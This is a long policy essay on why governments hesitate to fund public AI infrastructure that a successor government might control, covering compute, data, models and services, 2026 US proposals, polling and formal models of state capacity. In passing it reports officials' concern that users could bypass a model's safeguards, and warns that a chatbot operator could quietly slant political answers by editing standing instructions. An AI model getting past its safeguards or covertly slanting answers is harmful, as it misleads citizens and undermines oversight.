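# Why governments hesitate to fund public AI infrastructure that opponents could later control

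## What public AI infrastructure is and what a change of government can do to it

Public AI infrastructure is the computing power, data, models and services for artificial intelligence that are publicly funded and run by a public or non-profit body accountable to the public. Examples include a supercomputer that a university opens to researchers for training models and a chatbot that a ministry offers to citizens. Most writers shorten the term to "public AI", a phrase that Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) credits to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. An early definition in *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) covered only models that governments or other public bodies fund, supply and govern. The paper described several possible forms, including a national agency similar to a health service, a set of library-like organisations, and a public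 option, which is a publicly run model or service that a state offers alongside private ones.

Elections decide who directs public AI infrastructure. The party in office (the incumbent) pays for a data centre or a model that may take years to finish, and a rival party (the successor) may be in charge by the time it works. Turnover is the transfer of power from one to the other, or the probability of it. *European Public AI*, a policy brief by Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sets three tests for public AI: open and equal access, public goals, and public control through oversight, funding or direct operation. Any scheme that passes the test of public control gives elected politicians some say over it, and turnover passes that say to the successor. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani ask instead who pays, who has control and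 who decides the purpose. They want European voters to settle those questions at the ballot box, with national elections due in France and Italy in 2027, but a later election can change the answers.

Sovereign AI differs from public AI. It means AI capacity that a state can keep running without relying on foreign firms or governments, even if a private company owns all of it. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) places it on a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models to governments. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund is sovereign but not public, because it invests in private start-ups. In November 2026 it backed Fractile, a chip designer, according to the Cabinet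 Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Switzerland's language model Apertus is the reverse case, a public model that Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* classes as research or standards-setting rather than sovereign AI.

A new government that inherits shares in a chip start-up can sell them or put pressure on the management, while one that inherits a public computing centre controls its budget and, often, its appointments. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Trump and Sanders both spoke in favour of stakes in AI companies in 2026, which are in the same category as the start-up shares.

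### Four layers and their owners

Tarkowski and Sieker divide AI into five layers: compute, data, models, applications and software. The first four are enough for analyzing the effects of a change of government, because the software layer is largely shared code that anyone can copy.

Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. In some schemes a public institution has the machine itself, as with Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol or the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. The European Union's planned "gigafactories", sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, will instead be built and operated by consortia. The EU's joint supercomputing body will buy time on them together with member states, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains. A new government in a gigafactory country would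 therefore inherit a contract for computing time, rather than a machine as in Britain. Chips carry no political slant, so the political risk at this layer lies mostly in who gets time on them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations that control compute also set the agenda for what developers build and evaluate.

Data means the text, records and recordings on which developers train models. Ministries, archives and research institutes typically hold the public share. Between 2021 and 2024 the European Commission put €336 million into fourteen "data spaces", frameworks for voluntary sharing within a sector. The danger is repurposing, the use of an existing public system or dataset for something other than its original purpose. Health records used to train a diagnostic model could, under different ministers, help an immigration office find people.

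A model is the set of trained parameters that turns a question into an answer. Research consortia produce many of the public ones. OpenEuroLLM, for instance, brings together twenty European institutions with nearly €40 million in funding. The consortia often release open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, and no later government can in practice recall the copies. Models also have political content. According to Yew and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 spurred Korean work on domestic models when it described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to the South Korean government's position. If a government builds a model to reflect its own view of a border, its successor is likely to have its own views about what the model should say.

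The service is the part citizens use, either directly through a chatbot or through other software that queries the model. Every question costs money to answer, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) argues that public funding must cover this as well as training. The main provider for Apertus is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that runs on computing power from donors in several countries. Political risk is highest at this layer because people ask a chatbot about taxes, migration and candidates, and its operator can shift the answers by editing the standing instructions that the model receives with each query. The operator can do this without retraining the model, and users may not notice.

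As of late 2026, most of the large schemes provide computing power. The United States has the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing. Britain's AI Research Resource began with £250 million for two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol, and the government has pledged more than £1 billion towards making it twenty times larger by 2030 (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). By late 2025 the EU had chosen nineteen "AI factories", which add AI processors to its existing network of supercomputers, and in July 2026 it opened a €30 billion call for up to seven gigafactories. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, only about €1 billion of that had been committed, and the chips will be American. Eighteen member states have signed up to jointly buy computing time (Digital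 Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*), and after an extension the bidding runs into February 2027. Other schemes produce AI models. Spain has ALIA, a family of open language models in Spanish and the country's co-official languages, and Switzerland has Apertus, which it developed with its national supercomputing centre.

### What a successor can do to an inherited body

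A new government can cut a body's money, replace its leaders, change its purpose or abolish it.

Cutting funding is usually a new government's easiest option, because a budget lapses unless somebody renews it. Defunding means withdrawing so much money that a public body closes or can't do its work, whether or not the law behind it stays in force. It quickly affects compute, where electricity, staff and replacement chips are running costs. It has much less effect on an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded, although the updates stop. Projects that haven't been built yet are probably the most exposed. Salmon writes that Britain's plan for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh led to long arguments between the Labour government and its predecessor over whether the money for it existed.

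Replacing a public body's leaders changes neither the law nor the budget, so it is harder to notice and contest than changing either. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes an American example from outside AI. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night comedians' remarks about the president. He invoked "the public interest", a long-standing, loosely defined standard that was also available to earlier chairmen. A single appointment can begin capture, in which a party or private interest takes control of a public body and uses it for its own ends.

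Public computing infrastructure can be repurposed without hostile intent or a change of government. A 2024 amendment gave the EU's supercomputing body its AI factories and turned publicly owned machines towards AI training. A hostile government could also redirect public infrastructure with a single amendment.

Abolition tends to be the hardest change to make, at least where a statute created the body and the legislature has to vote again. A government may also abolish a body to help the public. In the late 1970s Jimmy Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. Kahn concluded that the board served the airlines so thoroughly that only closing it would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to close it. The R Street Institute presents this story as a warning about capture by industry. The story also suggests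 that making a public body impossible to abolish could leave the public stuck with it if industry captured it.

Insulation means rules on money, appointments or ownership that make a public body hard for later governments to direct. In an arm's-length arrangement, for example, government funds a body but does not direct its daily decisions. An insulating rule often blocks one action but leaves others open, so fixed terms protect board members but not the body's budget.

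### Three worries and their rivals

People may hesitate over public AI for different reasons. An incumbent may expect the next government to drop the project and waste the investment. It may also fear that the next government will keep the system and use it against the people who built it, for example through a slanted public chatbot or a dataset that identifies their supporters. Citizens may worry that the current government will misuse it, which would be a reason to object even if no election were due.

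A successor government could close a public AI service, wasting the investment, or use it against its opponents, but it usually cannot do both, since it cannot campaign through a chatbot it has closed. Data is an exception, because a government can end a programme and keep the records. The remedies for these two risks conflict. Making a service easy to switch off limits hostile use but leaves the investment insecure, while making it impossible to switch off protects the investment but gives a hostile successor more to gain from controlling it. Of the two risks, only hostile use gives an incumbent a reason to prefer a fragile service.

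In 2026, critics in the United States most directly voiced concern about misuse by the present government, though mainly in relation to state shareholdings in private firms. Bloomberg (2026), in *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea*, warned of government "dictating and distorting AI outputs" and intended the warning to apply regardless of one's view of the current administration. The R Street Institute cites US Steel as an existing example, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

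Tan and colleagues, who advocate public AI, accept as valid the concern that it will be inefficient and prone to capture. They reply that CERN, the European Research Council and the web standards body W3C resist capture and reward quality. These are good examples, but none of the three answers to a single national electorate, so they support the case for a body shared by many governments better than the case for a national agency.

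Several explanations for reluctance have nothing to do with who governs next:

- **Cost.** Private services spare a government the large upfront investment, as Tech Policy Press' *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* observes, and Tarkowski and Sieker, who favour public AI, concede that every euro spent on it is lost to other priorities while the benefits remain unproven.
- **Scale.** Public AI's *Airbus for AI* argues that even $500 million for a public data centre does not meaningfully compete with the leading American and Chinese laboratories. A public model that lags badly behind private ones risks irrelevance, which Vincent and colleagues thought perhaps the biggest risk of all.
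- **Weak technical capacity.** Governments struggle to hire the engineers, and the less a state can do itself the more it leans on contractors.
- **Industry opposition, and the belief that the market suffices.** Firms may lobby against a public competitor. Officials may also sincerely think that cheap private chatbots have met the need, or that regulation is the better tool.
- **Continued dependence.** If the chips are American anyway, a costly public data centre buys less independence than its sponsors hope.

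These explanations can hold alongside the fear of a successor, but they predict different behavior. If cost and weak capacity hold a government back, they should do so whether it is ahead or behind in the polls. Fear of a successor should grow as defeat becomes more likely, and should affect spending on chatbots and sensitive data more than spending on hardware. Public intervention in Europe has gone largely into computing capacity, which fits the fear of a successor, but could also be because hardware is the simplest thing to buy and industry has reason to welcome it. The reluctance is also not universal. Vanderbilt University's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) found many countries moving quickly to build public AI resources. An explanation therefore has to account for why governments build some layers more readily than others, and why they spend so little compared with private investors.

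### Why broadcasters and statistical agencies, and where the comparison is weak

Hardly any public AI schemes have existed through several changes of government, so direct evidence is thin. Public broadcasters and national statistical agencies have decades of experience with such changes. A broadcaster resembles a public chatbot in that the state funds it, it talks to citizens about politics, and parties expect it to be politically neutral. Political neutrality here means treating parties and contested opinions even-handedly, though each study measures it in its own way. A statistical agency resembles the data layer and parts of the model layer because it holds sensitive records, depends on specialists, and publishes findings that can embarrass the government that funds it. Vincent and colleagues also suggested that public AI projects work with census bodies on ways to evaluate models.

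The track records of public broadcasters and statistical offices may understate the risk of political interference at the service layer. Everyone who tunes in to a broadcaster hears the same bulletin, so any slant leaves a public trace. A chatbot answers each person separately and in private, which makes bias harder to spot and harder for outsiders to prove. Interference at a broadcaster or statistical office also has to pass through many journalists or statisticians, any of whom may refuse, resign or talk to the press, whereas a handful of engineers can alter a chatbot.

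Open weights limit what a new government can do, because downloaded copies of a model keep working after the project is closed, whereas closing a broadcaster silences it. Official statistics also have few substitutes, while a public AI service competes with private chatbots that most people already use, so it is less useful as a weapon and easier to let die. Public computing centres are more like other publicly funded research facilities than like broadcasters or statistical agencies. The broadcasters and agencies that people study most are also the ones that survived, and their rules may get the credit when the real reason was luck or a tolerant political culture.

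## What governments, critics and voters say

Politicians rarely say they are holding back on public AI because of who might govern next. Think tanks and commentators give this reason more often, though most of the critics among them would oppose a state-run model anyway. The record is fullest for the United States, where a public AI model, a compulsory public shareholding and a voluntary one all came up within a week around the start of June 2026.

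In September 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal tried to answer the objections they expected to public AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They expected critics to say that any burden on the leading American firms helps China, that a public system costs too much, that the federal government cannot hire or build fast enough, and that private companies already have the infrastructure. They did not list the risk of control by a hostile administration. They did acknowledge that federal agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they asked for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. They also wanted something far larger than the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which the CREATE AI Act would make permanent. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, published a passage-by-passage response that year, *A critique of the call for public AI*.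 He thought recruitment was the biggest hurdle, because the government offers neither the pay nor the working culture that AI specialists can get elsewhere. He mentioned abuse of power mainly to mock the idea that a government system would be free of conflicts of interest.

Elected politicians gave similar reasons in 2026. *Government stakes in AI* (Chalfant, 2026) collects four senators' views on federal shareholdings in AI firms. Mike Rounds, a Republican, feared that the government would tie itself to one company and then find a better one. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, did not want "big government owning Big Tech", though he was more open to a sovereign wealth fund. Angus King, an independent, saw a conflict of interest whenever a new rule might hurt a company the state partly owned. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, worried that rival bidders for defence contracts would assume the contest was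 fixed. None of the senators mentioned a successor government, and their objections would apply whichever party was in office.

The nearest thing to an official warning came from David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. The R Street Institute quotes him urging fellow conservatives to fear "Central Government AI" and to think harder about the regulations that some of them favoured. His warning to his own side makes most sense if someone else may later control the same tools, although the remarks R Street quotes do not mention the next election.

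### Three proposals from 2026

On 31 May the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein called for a publicly controlled AI model as capable as the best private ones. He also proposed cheap computing for universities and public agencies, guaranteed government purchases of AI that solves public problems, help for citizens in dealing with government offices, and money for new public datasets. These details come from a summary by the AI model Claude in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026). Of the three proposals, only Klein's would create public AI, while the other two would give the state shares in private firms.

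A bill from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, would take half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales through a one-time tax payable in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund created by his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act could not sell the shares or use its money to bail out the companies. Congress could spend 5 per cent of the shares' average market value each year, which Sanders's staff estimated would initially come to more than $1,000 per American. The shares would also carry votes. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026), Sanders called public representation on company boards "the more important point" because it would let the public block harmful decisions.

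Seven commissioners would cast those votes. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Had the bill passed in 2026, Donald Trump, whom Sanders called "a terrible president" in the NPR interview, would have made the first nominations. The list would narrow the president's choice, and the ban on sales would stop a later government from cashing in the shares. A president whose party also controlled Congress could still shape much of the commission. Some state investors commit to staying passive, but that would defeat the purpose of this bill. It is hard to tell from the design how much Sanders worried about a successor. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, so he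 had little reason to worry about who would run the fund.

The idea of donated shares came from OpenAI, and the White House liked it. OpenAI had suggested a "public wealth fund" earlier in the year, and under the version in Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), the company would give shares to the government. Anthropic did not take part. According to Cappelletti and Kim, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to meet Sanders and told him he could not support a 50 per cent stake but wanted to work with him on the general idea. Sanders remembered Altman as "not enthusiastic". Trump spoke of a partnership with the American public, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism for it existed.

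The administration had already made such deals. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counted 30 since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, including stakes in Intel and US Steel. Separate agencies made the investments, and any income goes back to the government with no stated use. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly twenty years, thought an AI fund would need consensus, discipline and strong governance, all of which he found "in short supply in today's Washington". The next administration would inherit shares acquired this way with hardly any rules on how to vote them or spend the proceeds.

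### The libertarian case

The R Street Institute argues that nobody knows in advance which AI designs and firms will succeed, and that competition is how an economy finds out. In its view, a government that part-owns AI companies has to decide which firms deserve support and which uses are acceptable. Agencies tend to protect whatever already exists, and companies then put their effort into pleasing officials. R Street cites OECD reports on state-owned enterprises, which describe political interference by the owners and the use of such firms for patronage and political finance. It also argues that a stake in a company gives officials extra ways to exert pressure over a model's design and what it may say. Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation, warns in the same article that a government monopoly on advanced AI could distort "the production of knowledge itself".

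That warning has less force against Klein's public option, which would leave private models in place for people to compare it with.

In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) thought that Sanders's tax would probably violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. They doubted that Trump's voluntary version would really be voluntary, because the firms depend on Washington for contracts, antitrust decisions and energy policy. Like Senator King, they expected a regulator to go easy on a company whose falling share price would cost the Treasury money. They also asked whether a shareholding could give the government access to chatbot users' data that it could not otherwise obtain.

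Huddleston and DeHaven also come close to the successor argument. In their account, Trump's share purchases set the precedent that Sanders, a democratic socialist, now wants to use on a much larger scale. Once the state owns companies, they write, the only remaining argument is over who wields that power and for which purposes. Sanders had a plan within about a year of the Republican administration's purchases. It had not become law, so the case shows how quickly opponents notice a new power but offers little evidence about whether they will obtain it.

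*The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026), published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group, argues that a government that is customer, regulator and shareholder at once will end up steering entire industries. It considers AI "aligned with political power" more dangerous than AI misaligned with humanity. The CEI economist Jeremy Nighohossian responded directly to Klein's idea in the Washington Examiner. In *The government has no business in AI* (2026), he argued that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, citing the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, and the tax service's ageing software. He added that the state would have to bid against the world's richest companies for scarce chips and engineers.

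Nighohossian then argued that later administrations could influence a public model. He said its designers must choose which sources it trusts, and the weight it gives to the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times* might depend on "who's in power". He thought Trump's second term had already shown how far a president's influence can reach across government. He added that future administrations might insist on union labour or American-made equipment in the data centres.

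His first argument weakens his second, because a model that is out of date at launch would have too few users to be worth slanting. Both dangers could be real only if the model were still good enough to attract the public, or if the government required people to use it, for example to claim a benefit. His conclusion also does not depend on elections. He believes the government should no more develop its own AI than its own mobile phone, so a guarantee of permanent neutrality would not persuade him.

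### What the advocates reply

Nathan Sanders, a Harvard-affiliated researcher, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier support public AI but share the libertarians' worry about shareholdings. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a fund that gains when the chipmaker Nvidia gains will support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They cite Norway's oil-funded sovereign wealth fund, whose large stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener. In their view, dependence on oil has also held the Norwegian government back on climate policy. They would share the wealth from AI through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on data centres' energy use, and influence the technology through a public option that private firms would have to match on price and quality.

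Separating the two goals deals with the objections of King, Kaine and Cato, since the government would own no part of the companies it regulates. It leaves open Nighohossian's question about who decides which sources the public model trusts. Sanders, Schneier and the lawyer Norman Eisen had faced that question two years earlier in *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (2024). They proposed a federal agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which then had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion. They admitted that such an agency would have to live with political change, and wrote that essential technologies cannot be "uprooted and replanted every four to eight years". They answered that control must go to democratic institutions that act in good faith.

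Their answer assumes good faith, which a hostile successor would lack. The agency would decide how to train and deploy the model, and the authors saw political oversight of those decisions as the main advantage over a private market. The next president would inherit that oversight. The article is still useful evidence because its authors feared a change of government and wanted to build a public model anyway. It appeared in March 2024, when a Democrat was president and an election was eight months away. By 2026, Sanders and Schneier were suggesting that either the federal government or a state could run the public option. State models would spread control across governments of both parties, though Sanders and Schneier did not give that as their reason.

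Tan and colleagues answer the charge of inefficiency by citing GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. They add that governments already spend public money on AI through procurement and could attach better conditions to it. Their examples show that public bodies can manage difficult engineering, but they show much less about whether public AI could stay neutral, since GPS doesn't have to answer questions on political subjects such as migration.

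Their more important reply is that public AI need not be government-run. Public money could support existing non-profit organisations, and they note that OpenAI once considered asking for such funding. They also point to Airbus for AI, a proposal for a joint enterprise of many national entities, each organised as a public utility. A later government could not appoint the managers of a non-profit outside the civil service, but it could still cut the grant or threaten to, so the arrangement protects a model's content better than the organisation's income. Having several national funders, as CERN does, would reduce that danger. OpenAI is an awkward example, however, because it began as a non-profit and by June 2026 was a business worth $850 billion. This suggests that an organisation can be free of political control and still drift towards private interests.

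Tan and colleagues also question whether the private alternative is any more stable, since companies can withdraw access at any time. In April 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba ended free access to its programming tool Qwen Code, and Meta was reportedly turning away from open-weight models. People who depend on a company's chatbot therefore also face sudden policy changes, and they cannot vote on them.

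### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The libertarian case is based on the assumption that private ownership keeps politicians from controlling AI. A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War tested that assumption.

Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified government work but excluded its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), the dispute was really about who decides where lawful and safe use ends and strategic necessity begins. Huddleston and DeHaven report that the government could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier, but instead labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", threatening the firm's access to the market. The administration denies that it retaliated unlawfully.

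In a second episode, the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because officials believed users could bypass its safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. The government gave no evidence or details, and Anthropic considered the problem limited. According to *The Cairo Review*, it remains unclear who had the authority to decide. In June Trump also signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and some AI executives reportedly now see this access as expected.

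The government did not own any part of the company in either episode. Contracts, security designations and informal pressure were enough, and the next administration inherits these just as it would a public agency. Trump had also used federal purchasing to influence models' political content, through a 2025 order against "woke AI". Powers over private AI can outlast the government that first claims them. Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests, and *The Cairo Review* describes the Trump administration as moving from that kind of oversight towards operational control.

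The dispute still gives the libertarians some support. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in public and could defend its refusal in court. The head of a federal AI agency who did the same could expect to be fired, and the replacement might comply within days. Lockwood had written in 2024 that he could not picture a successful company withholding important services to spite a president, because companies last longer than presidencies. Anthropic's refusal concerned particular uses, not a president, but it still went further than he had imagined. Huddleston and DeHaven draw the opposite lesson to the one drawn by the reply's supporters, and ask how the dispute would have gone if the government had been a large shareholder as well as a customer.

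On this evidence, private ownership seems to make political control slower, more public and more expensive, but it does not prevent it. The evidence is also only partly relevant to the fear of a slanted public chatbot, because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for military purposes and did not, in these accounts, try to change what it told ordinary citizens about politics.

### What voters say

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans whether the government can regulate AI, not whether it should run AI itself. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 44 per cent trusted the United States "a lot or some" to regulate the use of AI effectively, while 47 per cent had little or no trust. Democrats were the less trusting party, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Pew asked adults again on 17–23 February 2026 how much confidence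 they had in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively", and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) again found Democrats more doubtful. In a 2026 CBS News poll, two-thirds of respondents doubted that federal policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Democrats and independents were sceptical, and Republicans were divided.

The shift fits the idea that people trust a power less when their opponents hold it. A simpler explanation may be that Democrats who doubt the government will regulate AI effectively expect it not to try, because Trump campaigned against AI regulation and has reversed earlier federal oversight. Overall confidence has barely changed under presidents of different parties. Fox News polls in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put confidence in federal regulation of AI at 39 per cent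 in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2026.

Democrats distrust the people in charge but still support giving the government more power over AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats, 72 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans. The centre's topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists samples of 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found a similar pattern when it polled 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. According to the Star-Telegram, 76 per cent of Democrats, 64 per cent of Republicans and 63 per cent of independents favoured a "formal review process" for new models before wide release. The margin of error was 4.2 points, and wider for each party. If fear of the other side affected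 voters as it supposedly affects governments, Democrats should have been the most reluctant to let a Republican administration review models.

Voters seem wary of putting a president in charge of AI. When Fox News asked in late 2025 who should oversee it, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and only 11 per cent the president. Navigator Research found little difference between the parties, with 23 per cent trusting Democrats to handle AI and 25 per cent trusting Republicans.

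Support for public ownership of AI companies depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund, and 69 per cent were in favour, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026). Support was only slightly lower, at 64 per cent, when the question named Bernie Sanders as a backer, as InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reported. Yet a CNBC poll a few weeks later found voters wary of "government ownership in companies", according to Opinion Today (2026). A "public fund" is much the same thing as "government ownership", but the phrase suggests a dividend rather than control by officials.

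A June Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters found that they saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than big government (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 2026). But in Harbath's survey, *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, more respondents disapproved than approved of every government use of AI tested, including law enforcement and immigration. People who want the government to restrain AI companies may still not want it to use AI on the public.

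None of these questions covered a chatbot or model run by the government, or whether people would feel differently if the other party ran it. A pollster could test the successor argument cheaply by asking half the sample about a public AI service under the present administration and the other half about the same service under a president from the opposing party.

### Reasons and motives

The senators did not mention successors, but that is only weak evidence that they do not think about them. An incumbent who publicly refuses to build a model because the opposition might inherit it admits that it may lose, and implies that voters cannot be trusted to choose its replacement. Cost and fair competition are safer topics, so a politician who feared a successor might give the same speech as one who worried only about the budget. Internal papers would be better evidence, but governments usually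 keep them closed for years.

The critics' public arguments are no better a guide to why governments hesitate. R Street, Cato and CEI oppose state ownership in general, and the risk that a successor would control state-owned AI is only one of their many objections. They deserve some credit for consistency, because they attacked a Republican president and a left-wing senator in the same weeks, and partisans would probably have spared one of them. But their sincerity doesn't show why a finance ministry would turn down a request for a national model.

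Governments' actions are harder to fake than their statements, though they also need careful interpretation. The Trump administration took some 30 stakes in companies even though a Democratic successor could inherit them. But buying shares gives a government something to announce quickly, and it can sell them before it leaves office. A public language model may take most of a term to build, and would then answer voters' questions under whoever won the next election.

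## Formal models: when fear of losing office stops investment and when it prompts protection

Few politicians admit to fearing a successor, so economists and political scientists have studied the problem with formal models. They assume a government that cares mainly about its own supporters and may lose office, then work out what it would build. In some models, a government that expects to lose leaves the state weak because its opponents would inherit any new power. In others, it builds a new public body anyway and writes rules that constrain the next government. Nobody designed these models with AI in mind, so every application to AI below is an inference.

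### The value of a power that someone else may inherit

Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, studied why some governments invest in the ability to raise taxes and others do not. Their model has two groups of equal size and two periods. The group in office in the first period decides how much to spend on better tax collection, for example by training auditors. Power then passes to the other group with probability γ. Whoever governs in the second period can tax up to the limit the earlier investment allows.

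If the country has no urgent common need, the government gives the money to its own supporters, apart from whatever share institutions guarantee to the other side. That share, θ, runs from 0, where the party out of office gets nothing, to one half, where both groups get the same. One unit of revenue per head, handed to only half the population, comes to two units for each person who receives it. The governing group therefore gets 2(1 − θ) per head and the other group gets 2θ. The first-period government does not know which side it will be on, so it weights the two amounts by their probabilities. An extra unit of future revenue is worth:

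(1 − γ) · 2(1 − θ) + γ · 2θ

The cost is 1, because the incumbent's own supporters have to pay the extra tax too.

Suppose θ is 0.1. With a 20 per cent chance of losing office, the extra unit is worth 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.48, and the incumbent gains by investing. With a 60 per cent chance, it is worth 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84, and the incumbent does better by building nothing. If θ is 0.5, both groups get the same whoever governs, so the extra unit is worth 1 regardless of the chance of losing.

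| Chance of losing office (γ) | θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1 |

The formula simplifies to 1 + (1 − 2θ)(1 − 2γ). A government gains from investing when it is more likely than not to stay in office. Weak guarantees for the losing side increase both the gain to a government that stays and the loss to one that is replaced.

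The one-half threshold depends on the two groups being equally rich. *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) allows the groups to differ in wealth, and a group then favors a stronger state only if its chance of governing exceeds roughly its share of the country's productive wealth. A party whose supporters would pay most of the tax therefore needs better odds of staying in office before it favors a stronger state.

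Besley and Persson's papers define θ and γ in slightly different ways. In *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, θ is the weight that a government puts on its opponents' welfare, and the value is written as 2[(1 − θ) − γ(1 − 2θ)], which multiplies out to the same formula. *Weak States And Steady States* (Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson, 2010) defines θ as the opposition's share of government transfers, as in the example above. *The Origins of State Capacity* defines γ as the chance of holding power rather than losing it, so carrying numbers over from the other papers would reverse the result. The September 2009 revision of *State Capacity, Conflict and Development* sets θ at zero, which leaves 2(1 − γ), the first column of results in the table.

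A value above 1 doesn't guarantee a large investment. The government has to pay for the auditors now, with money it could give to its supporters, and each unit given to them is worth 2(1 − θ), or 1.8 in the example. Besley and Persson assume that the first small improvements cost almost nothing, so any net gain leads to some investment. A competitive language model has a high minimum cost, so even a government with a safe majority might well reject one on price alone. This is one reason it is hard to tell fear of a successor from ordinary thrift.

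### When both sides want the same thing

Turnover matters less when every group needs the same thing from the state. Besley and Persson's main example is defence. With probability φ, the country faces a threat so serious that each unit spent on defence is worth α to every citizen, where α is more than 2. Any government would then spend the revenue on defence, and the group that built the tax system benefits whether or not it is still in office. The full value becomes:

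φα + (1 − φ) · [(1 − γ) · 2(1 − θ) + γ · 2θ]

Consider the earlier government with a 60 per cent chance of losing office, which valued extra revenue at 0.84. If α is 2.5, an illustrative figure, a one-in-ten chance of a serious threat raises that value to 1.006, just enough to justify some investment. An even chance of a threat raises it to 1.67. If the threat is certain, the value no longer depends on γ.

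Besley and Persson extend this to any programme that benefits everyone, such as a universal health service. As an example of the effect of secure office, they cite Britain between 1715 and 1759, when the Whigs dominated Parliament and taxes rose from 16 to 20 per cent of GDP. But Britain also fought major wars in those decades, so the case cannot show whether taxes rose because the government was secure or because the country had a common need. Only statistical comparisons of many governments are likely to separate the two causes.

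The defence case gives advocates of public AI a good reason to present it as national security, as Sitaraman and Pascal did in 2024. If the parties agree that dependence on foreign firms is dangerous, an incumbent can build without worrying much about who governs next. But if one party sees imported chips as a threat and the other sees them as sensible trade, they will value the same data centre differently, and the chance of losing office matters again.

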